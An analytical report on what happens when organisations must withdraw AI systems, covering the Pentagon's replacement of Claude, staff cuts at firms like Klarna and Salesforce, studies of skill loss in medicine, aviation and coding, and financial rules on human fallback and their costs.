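Pentagon leaders expected an easier change than the contractors did. On 17 March Michael said he was "pretty confident" that the military could replace Claude before the deadline. He argued that the leading models had proved largely interchangeable, with very similar workflows, "so the disruption is, we think, minimal". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* reported that the department had already deployed OpenAI's models and planned to add Gemini next. But on the same day, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

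Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Michael had led the failed negotiations and had an interest in showing that the military did not need Anthropic. Several of the people who complained to Reuters liked Claude and wanted to keep it, and contractors may earn more when a change is complicated.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Their hesitation made sense because the courts and negotiators kept Claude's return possible for months.

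Within about a week of the first announcement, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They had large contracts to protect, and most were probably small enough to change tools without a long approval process. One Pentagon official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

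### When use ended

On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI systems on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). On 10 September, after both deadlines had passed, Michael told reporters that the move was about 90% complete and would be finished by the end of the month.

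Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reported Michael as saying that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. A contractor had told Reuters the opposite, calling Claude the best and saying that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither man gave test results. The models may have improved between the two reports, or the men may have been describing different tasks.

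On Monday 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson confirmed this to the trade publication MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. The department therefore seems to have stopped between late September and 5 October, about seven months after the order and a month or more after the deadlines. The BBC could not establish why this took longer than planned.

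Accounts of when Maven stopped using Claude appear to conflict. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said that staff had used Claude throughout the dispute, including through Maven, and Kahn thought Claude's deep integration into Maven explained the delay. These accounts could both be partly right if Palantir had moved its main workflows early while some users kept access to Claude, but the published statements do not settle the question.

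Michael was nearly right about the timing, missing the deadline by weeks, whereas Saunders's estimate implied that some replacements would finish in 2027. However, Saunders was talking about certifying new systems, and the Pentagon's statement is only about stopping the old one. A department can stop using a model before it has a certified replacement for every task, but work would then slow down or more people would use Excel. Michael's forecast of minimal disruption is harder to judge, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published figures on how much work it did before, during and after the change.

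One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer would take four hours on government systems. The difference does not measure what the Pentagon lost, because the official blamed the government's unclassified AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude might have been nearly as slow under the same restrictions.

### Whether the cost held the government back

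Hegseth announced the order despite the likely disruption, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, when the military had no other model running on its classified networks. This is evidence against a simple form of the claim that governments will not withdraw AI they depend on. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because officials expected rival models to take over within months and did not think they were choosing to go without AI.

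The difficulty of stopping may still have shaped the order. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX at once, but the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude, kept using it in a war and offered exemptions for work with no alternative. Davies warned in her memo of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", which is hard to reconcile with continued use unless stopping immediately looked worse. Another possible explanation is that the faulty aircraft could have crashed on any flight, whereas the Pentagon was partly concerned about what Anthropic or an adversary might do in future, which left more time for a gradual change.

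The government also cited its dependence on Claude as a reason to remove it. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In other words, the Pentagon feared that its supplier could withdraw the model and leave it without a fallback. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. A customer with this fear may accept the disruption of a planned withdrawal to avoid a sudden one, so dependence can give an authority a reason to order a withdrawal as well as a reason to avoid it.

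The courts gave little visible weight to the burden of removing Claude. In April, the same appeals court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges left the Pentagon to decide whether losing Claude would hurt operations.

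The Pentagon and its contractors appear to have covered their own switching costs, which a department with a very large budget can do more easily than most companies. Boeing paid airlines for some of their losses, but Anthropic opposed the order and sued, so compensation by the manufacturer cannot explain why the order was bearable. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

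### Another AI model as the fallback

Other AI remained available in all three cases, so the orders are a poor test of human fallback, though they do help show how well one model can replace another.

A rival model has some advantages over the fallbacks in the earlier cases. It accepts the same kind of written instructions, so users can start without being retrained first. Its supplier can also serve many new customers at once if it has enough computers, whereas airlines could not find hundreds of spare jets and a city cannot find thousands of new drivers overnight. Michael expected the leading models to become even more alike as their developers trained them on similar tasks. On that view, Claude was "substitutable", in Shelby's term.

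Events over the following seven months support this only in part. Coverage depended less on how good the rival models were than on whether they had permission to run on classified networks and whether someone had rebuilt the tools around them. ChatGPT already existed, but it could not help with classified work until the Pentagon had approved and connected it. A customer that keeps two models approved and in regular use pays more in ordinary years but would avoid much of that delay.

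Switching between models also leaves work organised as it was. Pentagon staff moved from one AI tool to another, and they already made the decisions that the tools informed. The Pentagon did not have to rehire analysts it had dismissed or retrain a whole department in a forgotten task. Italian programmers still wrote code, and Fable 5's customers returned to a slightly older version of the same product.

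None of the orders required a whole organisation to go back to human work. An order against AI agents from every developer would, and so would a fault shared by all the leading models. The Pentagon's use of Excel is only limited evidence of what that would involve. Excel worked for some data searches, and the staff doing them had used Claude for less than two years and had done the same searches without it before.

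## The staff and skills left once AI agents do the work

The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel still had their jobs and still knew how to do the searches. A company that has run on AI agents for years may have fewer people, and those who stayed may have forgotten the task or never learned it. It may also have far more work to do than before the agents arrived. These losses multiply, so as a rough guide:

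coverage = staff × unaided output per person ÷ volume of work

Suppose that since adopting AI agents, a company has kept 70% of its staff, each of them can do 80% of what they once did unaided, and the volume of work has doubled. Without the agents, the staff could cover 0.7 × 0.8 ÷ 2, or 28%, of the work. Any one of these changes alone would have left them able to cover at least half.

### Companies that cut staff

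In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not considered all its business needs, and let the 45 people keep their jobs.

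Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further with automation and only partly reversed it. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Its workforce had meanwhile shrunk from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 2,900, mostly because it did not replace people who left.

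Neither company withdrew its AI. The bank corrected a bad forecast within weeks, before the affected staff had left, and Klarna added staff around a system that still handled most of the work. Both cases suggest that a company can restore a few customer service jobs quickly. Replacing the work of 853 agents at once, which Klarna has not had to do, would be a different problem.

Other companies have made deeper cuts. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents had taken over part of the work. To return to 9,000, Salesforce would have to add about 4,000 people, equal to 80% of the support staff it had left. It said it had moved hundreds of employees into other roles, so it could recall some of them, but it would have to hire most of the 4,000 from outside the company.

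There is little good data on how often companies reverse job cuts made because of AI. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed business leaders in 2025 and found that 39% had made people redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies, but that figure doesn't show how many rehired people. Visier, another workforce software company, reported in the same year that about 5.3% of laid-off employees at 142 companies had returned to their former employer. It counted layoffs of every kind, so the rate for cuts related to AI could be higher or lower.

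A company can also lose its human fallback without dismissing anyone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites early studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. In that case, the company has no laid-off staff to rehire. The loss also takes years to appear, because senior staff can still do the work until they retire.

Even a modest staff cut would be hard to undo where training takes a long time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 participants. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% compared with the standard practice of reading each mammogram twice, and doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The trial did not test staff cuts. But a screening service that cut its readers by the same proportion would need about 79% more reading capacity if it had to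 withdraw the AI, and radiologists take years to train.

Frimpong (2026) writes in *AI Debris* that organisations often assume ability will come back by itself once a system is gone. He calls the shortfall in ability "capability debris", including the loss of know-how that nobody wrote down and people's lower confidence in their own decisions. The idea is plausible, but he has no data on how long the shortfall lasts. He also points out that little is published after a withdrawal. For example, Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool after finding that it penalised women, and no independently verified account shows how its recruiters worked afterwards.

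### Why a human backup loses practice

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the basic problem among people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. An operator who only watches loses skill through lack of practice. Yet the machine tends to fail when something unusual has happened, and the operator then needs more skill than normal running requires. As the machine gets more reliable, the operator gets less practice, and the rare failures are harder to handle.

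Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of operators would mask this problem. They had learned by running the plant manually, and their skill made the automated plant look safe, but their successors would not have that experience.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Agents ask users to approve so many steps that the users stop paying close attention. They also produce plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them. In one study the paper cites, developers had grown so distant from the code they were supposed to review that they struggled to fix even simple problems. However, this is a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents comes from users' self-reports.

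When an authority orders AI agents withdrawn, staff face an easier task than in the emergencies that concerned Bainbridge. The work is mostly routine, and the authority can give notice, as the Pentagon did. Staff need only the competence they used to have, and they have some time to recover it. How much they have lost and how fast they can regain it therefore matter more than whether they could take over immediately.

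People can safely lose some skills. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and errors usually do little harm. They worry more about language models, which could weaken broader abilities such as critical reasoning and writing. The calculator argument also holds only if the tool stays available. If an authority may one day order people to stop using a tool, they need to remember how to do the work without it, however reliable it is.

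### Skills that last and skills that fade

Pilots do not lose all their skills at the same rate. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots were a little rusty at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, but still did both reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The study was small and did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so it is more useful for comparing skills than for measuring how much they had declined.

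Relearning can be fast for the skills that last. In a 1962 experiment, Fleishman and Parker trained people on a demanding task similar to instrument flying, then tested them again after breaks of up to two years. They had lost very little skill and regained most of what they had lost within minutes of practice. The Finnish accountants, who had to relearn rules and judgement rather than a physical skill, took about two years to show clear improvement. Most of the work companies give to AI agents resembles the accountants' task more than the pilots' control of the aircraft.

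Colonoscopy offers the most direct tests of how AI affects doctors' skills, because doctors record what they find in every examination and hospitals can switch the AI off. The software marks possible polyps on the camera's video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations done without it, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

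If lost skill caused that fall, it cut the doctors' unaided performance by about a fifth in three months, which seems fast for people who had each done thousands of examinations. They may have concentrated less on days without the software, which would matter just as much to patients but would be easier to correct. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. Sánchez classes the result as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect because it comes from one before-and-after comparison.

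A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
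|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. On average, they also found polyps more often after the software was removed than before it was introduced, mainly because the three who had found polyps least often at the start did few of the later examinations. The difference nearly disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last.

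The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations each after the software was removed, so almost all the evidence for that group comes from the other four. The study also had no comparison group that never used the software.

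The two studies can both be right. The Polish one counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, many of the extra adenomas found with the software were 5 millimetres or smaller. A doctor who had stopped looking carefully for the smallest ones would therefore do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. The software also did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. They each did about 180 examinations with it, a short exposure compared with the accountants' seven years.

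Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the later work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with the software, though six people are too few to settle the matter. On the evidence so far, unaided output per person in colonoscopy is between 80% and 100% of its earlier level, and the low end comes from a single study.

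### People who learn the job with AI

Most experiments that take AI away test whether people learned a skill in the first place, rather than whether experts lose one. Learning still matters for a fallback because staff leave and are replaced. If 15% of a team leaves each year and every newcomer learns the job with agents, after five years only 44% of the team will have done the job without them.

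In a randomised trial run by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant, which was able to write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors. The group with AI scored 17% lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

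Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In the three where people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, where people relied on the AI to write or repair the code, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. However, each pattern had only a few people in it, and developers chose their own way of working, so the stronger developers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

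The quiz came immediately after less than an hour's work, so it shows that people can finish a task without learning it, but not how much they would know after a year in the job. Most of the developers were experienced, and the trial did not test whether they had lost general programming ability.

Longer and larger studies give mixed results:

- In a trial that Fan reviews, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. They did 48% better than others during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers produced no detectable loss.
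- *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite. Students who had AI in a study session did better on a test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules during the first test, but a gain remained when the analysis excluded them.
- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice looked like AI use improved more slowly, while those on the rosters of elite competitions did not.

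Studies that let people choose whether to use AI should be interpreted with particular care. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 11% fewer per minute without it than people who had not asked (3.42 against 3.86). But people who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask, which could explain some of the gap. Fan's conclusion that no study yet shows whether AI is weakening skills across the population seems right.

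*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Sankaranarayanan that comes closest to a withdrawal of AI. People built software with AI and then had to maintain it without AI. Those who had used AI freely failed 77% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had used it with structured support. Both groups had built the software equally fast, so a manager who looked only at output would not have expected the difference. The comparison does not show how people who had built the software by hand would have done.

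### Work that outgrows the staff

A company that kept all its staff, with their skills intact, could still be unable to go back to working without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been made part of the product.

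The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. An active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI. The number of developers had also grown, so the company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level.

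AI may not have caused all of this, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting, relative to coworkers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. They found little sign that developers had gamed the target, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

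These figures give a rough idea of how much of the work staff could cover if the company had to withdraw its AI tools, on the optimistic assumption that nobody had lost any skill.

| Assumption | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Staff of April 2026, and AI caused only the 1.46-fold rise | 68% |
| Staff of April 2026, each back at the output of early 2025 | 48% |
| Staff numbers and output per person both back at early 2025 | 32% |

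Coverage would be even lower if measured in lines of code, because each change is now larger. As the last row shows, rehiring everyone who used to do a job may not restore the service, because they produced enough for the old demand and the company now produces three times as much.

The company may not need three times as much work. It was a viable business in early 2025, and He and colleagues stress that they measured activity, not the value of the code. If much of the extra work was optional, the company could drop it and lose less than the table implies. But some of it cannot be undone. The company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, and people would have to maintain all of it if the agents were withdrawn. Customers would also expect to keep the features they had been using.

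Staff would know less about that code than they knew about the old code, because the number of people able to review changes grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company was merging or closing nearly as many changes a month without human review as its entire monthly output in early 2025.

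This does not appear to have damaged the product so far. The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, though their measures would miss slow deterioration. The harm would come from withdrawing the AI. If the order covered every AI tool, the company would lose the tools that write code and the tools that review it at the same time, a common-mode failure that would leave developers to write and review everything themselves.

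The company gave staff unlimited AI tools and pressed staff to use them, so its growth in output is probably near the upper end for 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and found traceable AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. Those changes got a human review less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, they found no such gap. The difference across the 224 organisations may therefore come partly from which people and projects use AI most. In both studies, though, human review declined as AI use spread.

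The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much would stop without it, because people who direct an AI can go back to doing the work themselves. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of the changes, but without it the staff could still have produced roughly half to two thirds as many. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers could also go back to writing code if they still had the skill, so coverage without Claude would not necessarily be under 20%. Estimating it would require knowing how much Anthropic's total output per engineer had grown, which the 80% figure does not show.

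### What service outages can test

AI services sometimes fail for a few hours, and economists have used some of these short, unplanned withdrawals as natural experiments. Cheng, Lin and Zhao's *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. Investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to interpret the news, and some waited or stayed out of the market instead of interpreting it themselves.

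An outage shows how much people depend on AI agents better than it shows how well they could work without them. A developer who expects the service back by the afternoon has little reason to write the code by hand, so output may fall further than it would in a withdrawal that lasts for months. An outage is also easier to handle in some ways, because people can catch up the next day and nobody has to maintain unfamiliar code for long or train new staff. A company that copes well with a three-hour outage may only have postponed the work.

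Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, long enough to limit how much work programmers could put off until it returned. The largest estimate of the drop in their output was 6.4%. The figures from He and colleagues imply a loss of 32% to 52% at one company three years later. The comparison is loose because the Italians could still use other AI tools. But AI in 2023 also could not write most of a company's code.

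Companies could learn more from AI outages than they appear to have published. They could record which tasks people completed by hand, which they postponed, which they moved to another model, and how many errors were later found in the work done by hand. A manager who sees only the day's total output cannot tell whether a team can do the work without the AI or just waited for it to return.

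## Rules that require a working fallback

A firm can find out whether its staff could manage without AI agents by switching the agents off for part of the work and seeing what gets done. Shelby wants financial firms to run this test routinely. British rules already require these firms to identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each would be tolerable, and stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. But he argues that in many firms one department checks whether an AI system is accurate and fair, another plans for disruption, and neither asks what would happen to the service without the system.

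### Shelby's tiers and tests

Shelby ranks each AI system by how much an important service depends on it and how easily the firm could carry on without it.

| Tier | Importance | What could replace the system | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing | Inform the board, plan an exit and redesign the service so that something could |
| 2 | High | Another model, a manual process or a simpler program | Rehearse the switch regularly |
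| 3 | Low | Nothing | Keep the system out of critical services |
| 4 | Low | Another model or supplier | Monitor it as usual |

In one of his examples, a bank replaces a rules-based payment-monitoring program with a machine-learning model. The new model is in Tier 1 if the bank scraps the old program and has no other way to do the work, but in Tier 2 if the bank keeps the old rules in working order.

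Tier 2 includes fallbacks that would perform very differently after a government order. A bank with a second AI supplier and a bank with a staffed manual process both belong there. Either bank could continue if an authority withdrew one company's model, but only the bank with the staff could continue if it withdrew every AI agent. Under that second order, the other bank would belong in Tier 1. A firm worried about such an order would need to rank its systems again, assuming no other AI is available.

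Every system above Tier 4 needs a fallback where one is possible, and Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". By "control" he means a measure that actually reduces risk. His tests of human oversight are staffing, competence and exercise, and earlier cases show why a firm needs to pass all three:

- Staffing. Britain's main air traffic centre had people who could enter flight plans by hand, but not nearly enough for a busy period.
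- Competence. The Finnish accounting firm still had its accountants, but they lacked the skill.
- Exercise. Neither organisation had rehearsed at full scale.

Shelby does not say how many staff are enough, how accurate they need to be or how often they should practise. His paper is conceptual and has no data from firms that have tried the method. A supervisor could combine the three tests by measuring coverage on a normal day with the AI switched off, counting only the work that staff complete correctly.

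Firms also need a rule for when to switch to the fallback. Shelby describes a lender whose credit model becomes less accurate as the firm takes on a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time, so monitoring that checks only for outages misses the problem. He therefore wants firms to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure, and to switch to the fallback when the model makes that many.

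### What the rules require

Financial services have the most developed rules on fallbacks. The main ones are Britain's operational resilience regime and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has interpreted for AI. The EU's AI Act covers many other industries as well. None of these rules generally requires a firm to keep people who could do the work by hand.

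| Rule | Status | What the firm needs | Is a change of supplier enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK resilience regime | Binding | Services that stay within a set limit of disruption | Yes, if the service stays within the limit |
| DORA | Binding | Tested plans for leaving a supplier | Yes, or the firm can bring the service in-house |
| BaFin guidance | Not binding | AI models and data that it can move elsewhere | Yes |
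| AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | People who can oversee and stop the system | The Act does not require a replacement |

The British regime comes closest to requiring human fallback because firms are judged on the result. If a plausible crisis includes the loss of every suitable AI model, a firm may find that only people can keep the service within its limit. But the firm chooses its own scenarios, and it could assume a second supplier would still be available. Shelby reports that the Financial Conduct Authority does not intend to write rules specific to AI. In May 2026 the authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber attacks, which reinforced existing expectations about recovery but added no rules.

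DORA has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers and investment firms, among others, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Article 28 of the full text, also on EUR-Lex, sets out the exit duties for outside technology services that support a critical or important function. These services can include AI models. The firm must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its clients. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. Moving the service in-house could mean running a similar model on the firm's own computers, so even this option does not require a return to human work.

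Article 30 of DORA requires the contract to include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. This would help a bank that leaves a supplier over price or quality, but it would be little use if a government ordered the supplier to switch a model off the same day, as nearly happened with Claude Fable 5. DORA also requires contingency measures, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires an exit plan for each contract that accounts for long interruptions and unexpected termination. The same regulation requires firms to retain enough skill to oversee their suppliers' services, but a manager with that skill may still be unable to decide a claim.

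DORA's most useful contribution to a human fallback is its requirement that firms test their continuity plans at least once a year, and again after major changes to critical systems. A more detailed standard on EUR-Lex requires the tests to challenge the plan's assumptions and check whether staff, suppliers and systems can respond adequately. The scenarios include the failure of a supplier, a service whose quality has become unacceptable, and the absence of a critical number of staff. A firm might respond to the last of these with more automation. If a firm plans for people to take over from an AI agent, it should have to show that they can. But a firm that plans to use a second model can pass without testing anyone's ability to do the work.

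BaFin's guidance, *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025), applies these duties to AI. It advises firms to make sure they can export their models, training data and configuration scripts, and to store copies independently of the cloud supplier. It warns that a supplier's proprietary AI features can make switching take more time, money and expertise. For AI that supports critical functions, firms should regularly test scenarios such as a cloud failure or corrupted data. The chapter on running and retiring AI systems explains how to move a model but doesn't explain how to hand its work back to people.

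Supervisors elsewhere have mostly discussed the problem without adding duties. The JFSC's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026) includes a scenario in which an outside AI service fails, but it creates no new requirements. *FIFAI II*, a workshop report from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, lists operational resilience among five areas where AI could amplify risk across the financial system. In April 2026, American regulators replaced their main guidance on banks' models for the first time in 15 years. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes the new version for not specifying who is responsible when one AI agent's errors spread to others.

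### Oversight in the AI Act and the lost American principle

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 15 allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

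A loan officer could meet these requirements without being able to assess an application unaided. The officer needs to recognise that something is wrong and stop the system, but the Act does not specify who would then decide the remaining applications. Someone who has never assessed a loan may struggle to spot a bad decision, so serious oversight could indirectly preserve some skill. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Those people have to keep doing part of the task, and the same approach could work for other high-stakes decisions.

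In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which named "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback" as one of five principles. Under this principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human where appropriate, and to reach a person if the system failed or made a mistake. The document also called for trained operators and for organisations to maintain the human process. The blueprint was not binding, but a March 2024 memo from the White House budget office made part of it a requirement for federal agencies, which had to offer an opt-out from certain AI decisions where practicable. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025, keeping human review and appeals for some decisions but dropping the opt-out.

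The principle protected individuals who wanted a human decision, but it would also have helped preserve a fallback. If 3% of applicants choose a human, the agency needs staff who decide real cases every day. They could not replace the whole system, but they could train others.

### Whether practice preserves skill

Airlines offer some of the best evidence, because pilots must stay ready to take over from an autopilot that rarely fails. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. This suggests that regular practice preserves a skill better than years of past experience, although the researchers did not assign pilots to long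 or short routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Short-haul pilots get this practice at almost no extra cost because they do it on passenger flights. Training for rare emergencies costs more. In 2013 the FAA required American airlines to give pilots extra simulator training, including slow flight and stall recovery, partly by hand. It estimated that the whole rule would cost the industry $274 million to $354 million and bring benefits of $689 million, mainly from fewer accidents. The estimates show that a regulator can justify spending on skills that most pilots will never need in an emergency, but they were forecasts and covered other training too, so they don't show that the manual practice alone was worth its cost.

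Practising one part of a job may not preserve the rest. The pilots Casner studied kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that go with them. Similarly, an insurer that has staff fill in a few claims forms each year could find that they remember the forms but forget how to judge a doubtful claim. A useful drill therefore has to include difficult cases.

Most hospitals have written procedures for working on paper when their electronic records go down, but these often fail. Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime*, examined 76 safety reports from such periods. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the procedures or the hospital had none, and only 28% described staff carrying out the procedures successfully. Staff tend to file safety reports when something goes wrong, so these figures probably exaggerate how often the procedures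 fail. The study also did not compare hospitals that held drills with those that did not.

Banks may have the same weakness. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* says that banks' continuity plans look robust on paper, with manual reviews and rules for rerouting work, but questions whether they would work in practice. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off Bank AI* argues that a kill switch without a tested fallback is a vulnerability, not a safety measure. It says the fallback could be manual processing, simpler rules, a reduced service or another system. Both articles are commentary, and published results from drills in which a bank worked without its AI would be far more informative.

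### The price of a fallback

Suppose an insurer's claims service is worth $1 million a day. The insurer once employed 100 claims handlers and now employs 20, who use AI agents to handle the same number of claims. If an authority withdrew the agents for 60 days, the 20 handlers could do 20% of the work, assuming they had kept their skills, and the lost service would be worth $48 million. With 50 capable handlers, the insurer could do half the work, and the loss would be $30 million, or $18 million less.

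Suppose each employee costs $80,000 a year. Employing 30 people purely as a reserve would cost the insurer $2.4 million a year, which is worthwhile if the chance of such a withdrawal exceeds about 13% a year. The insurer could instead choose 30 people who have other jobs in the company and have all 50 handle claims by hand for ten days a year. This practice would take 500 working days, a little over two full-time posts, and cost about $180,000, which is worthwhile if the annual chance of a withdrawal exceeds 1%.

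The second price allows for slower work, because it assumes that practice days produce nothing. But the number of claims left over each day still depends on how many handlers practise at once. Each handler settles five times as many claims with agents as by hand, so if all 20 practised on the same day, 80% of that day's claims would be left over. If four practised while the rest worked normally, 16% would be left over.

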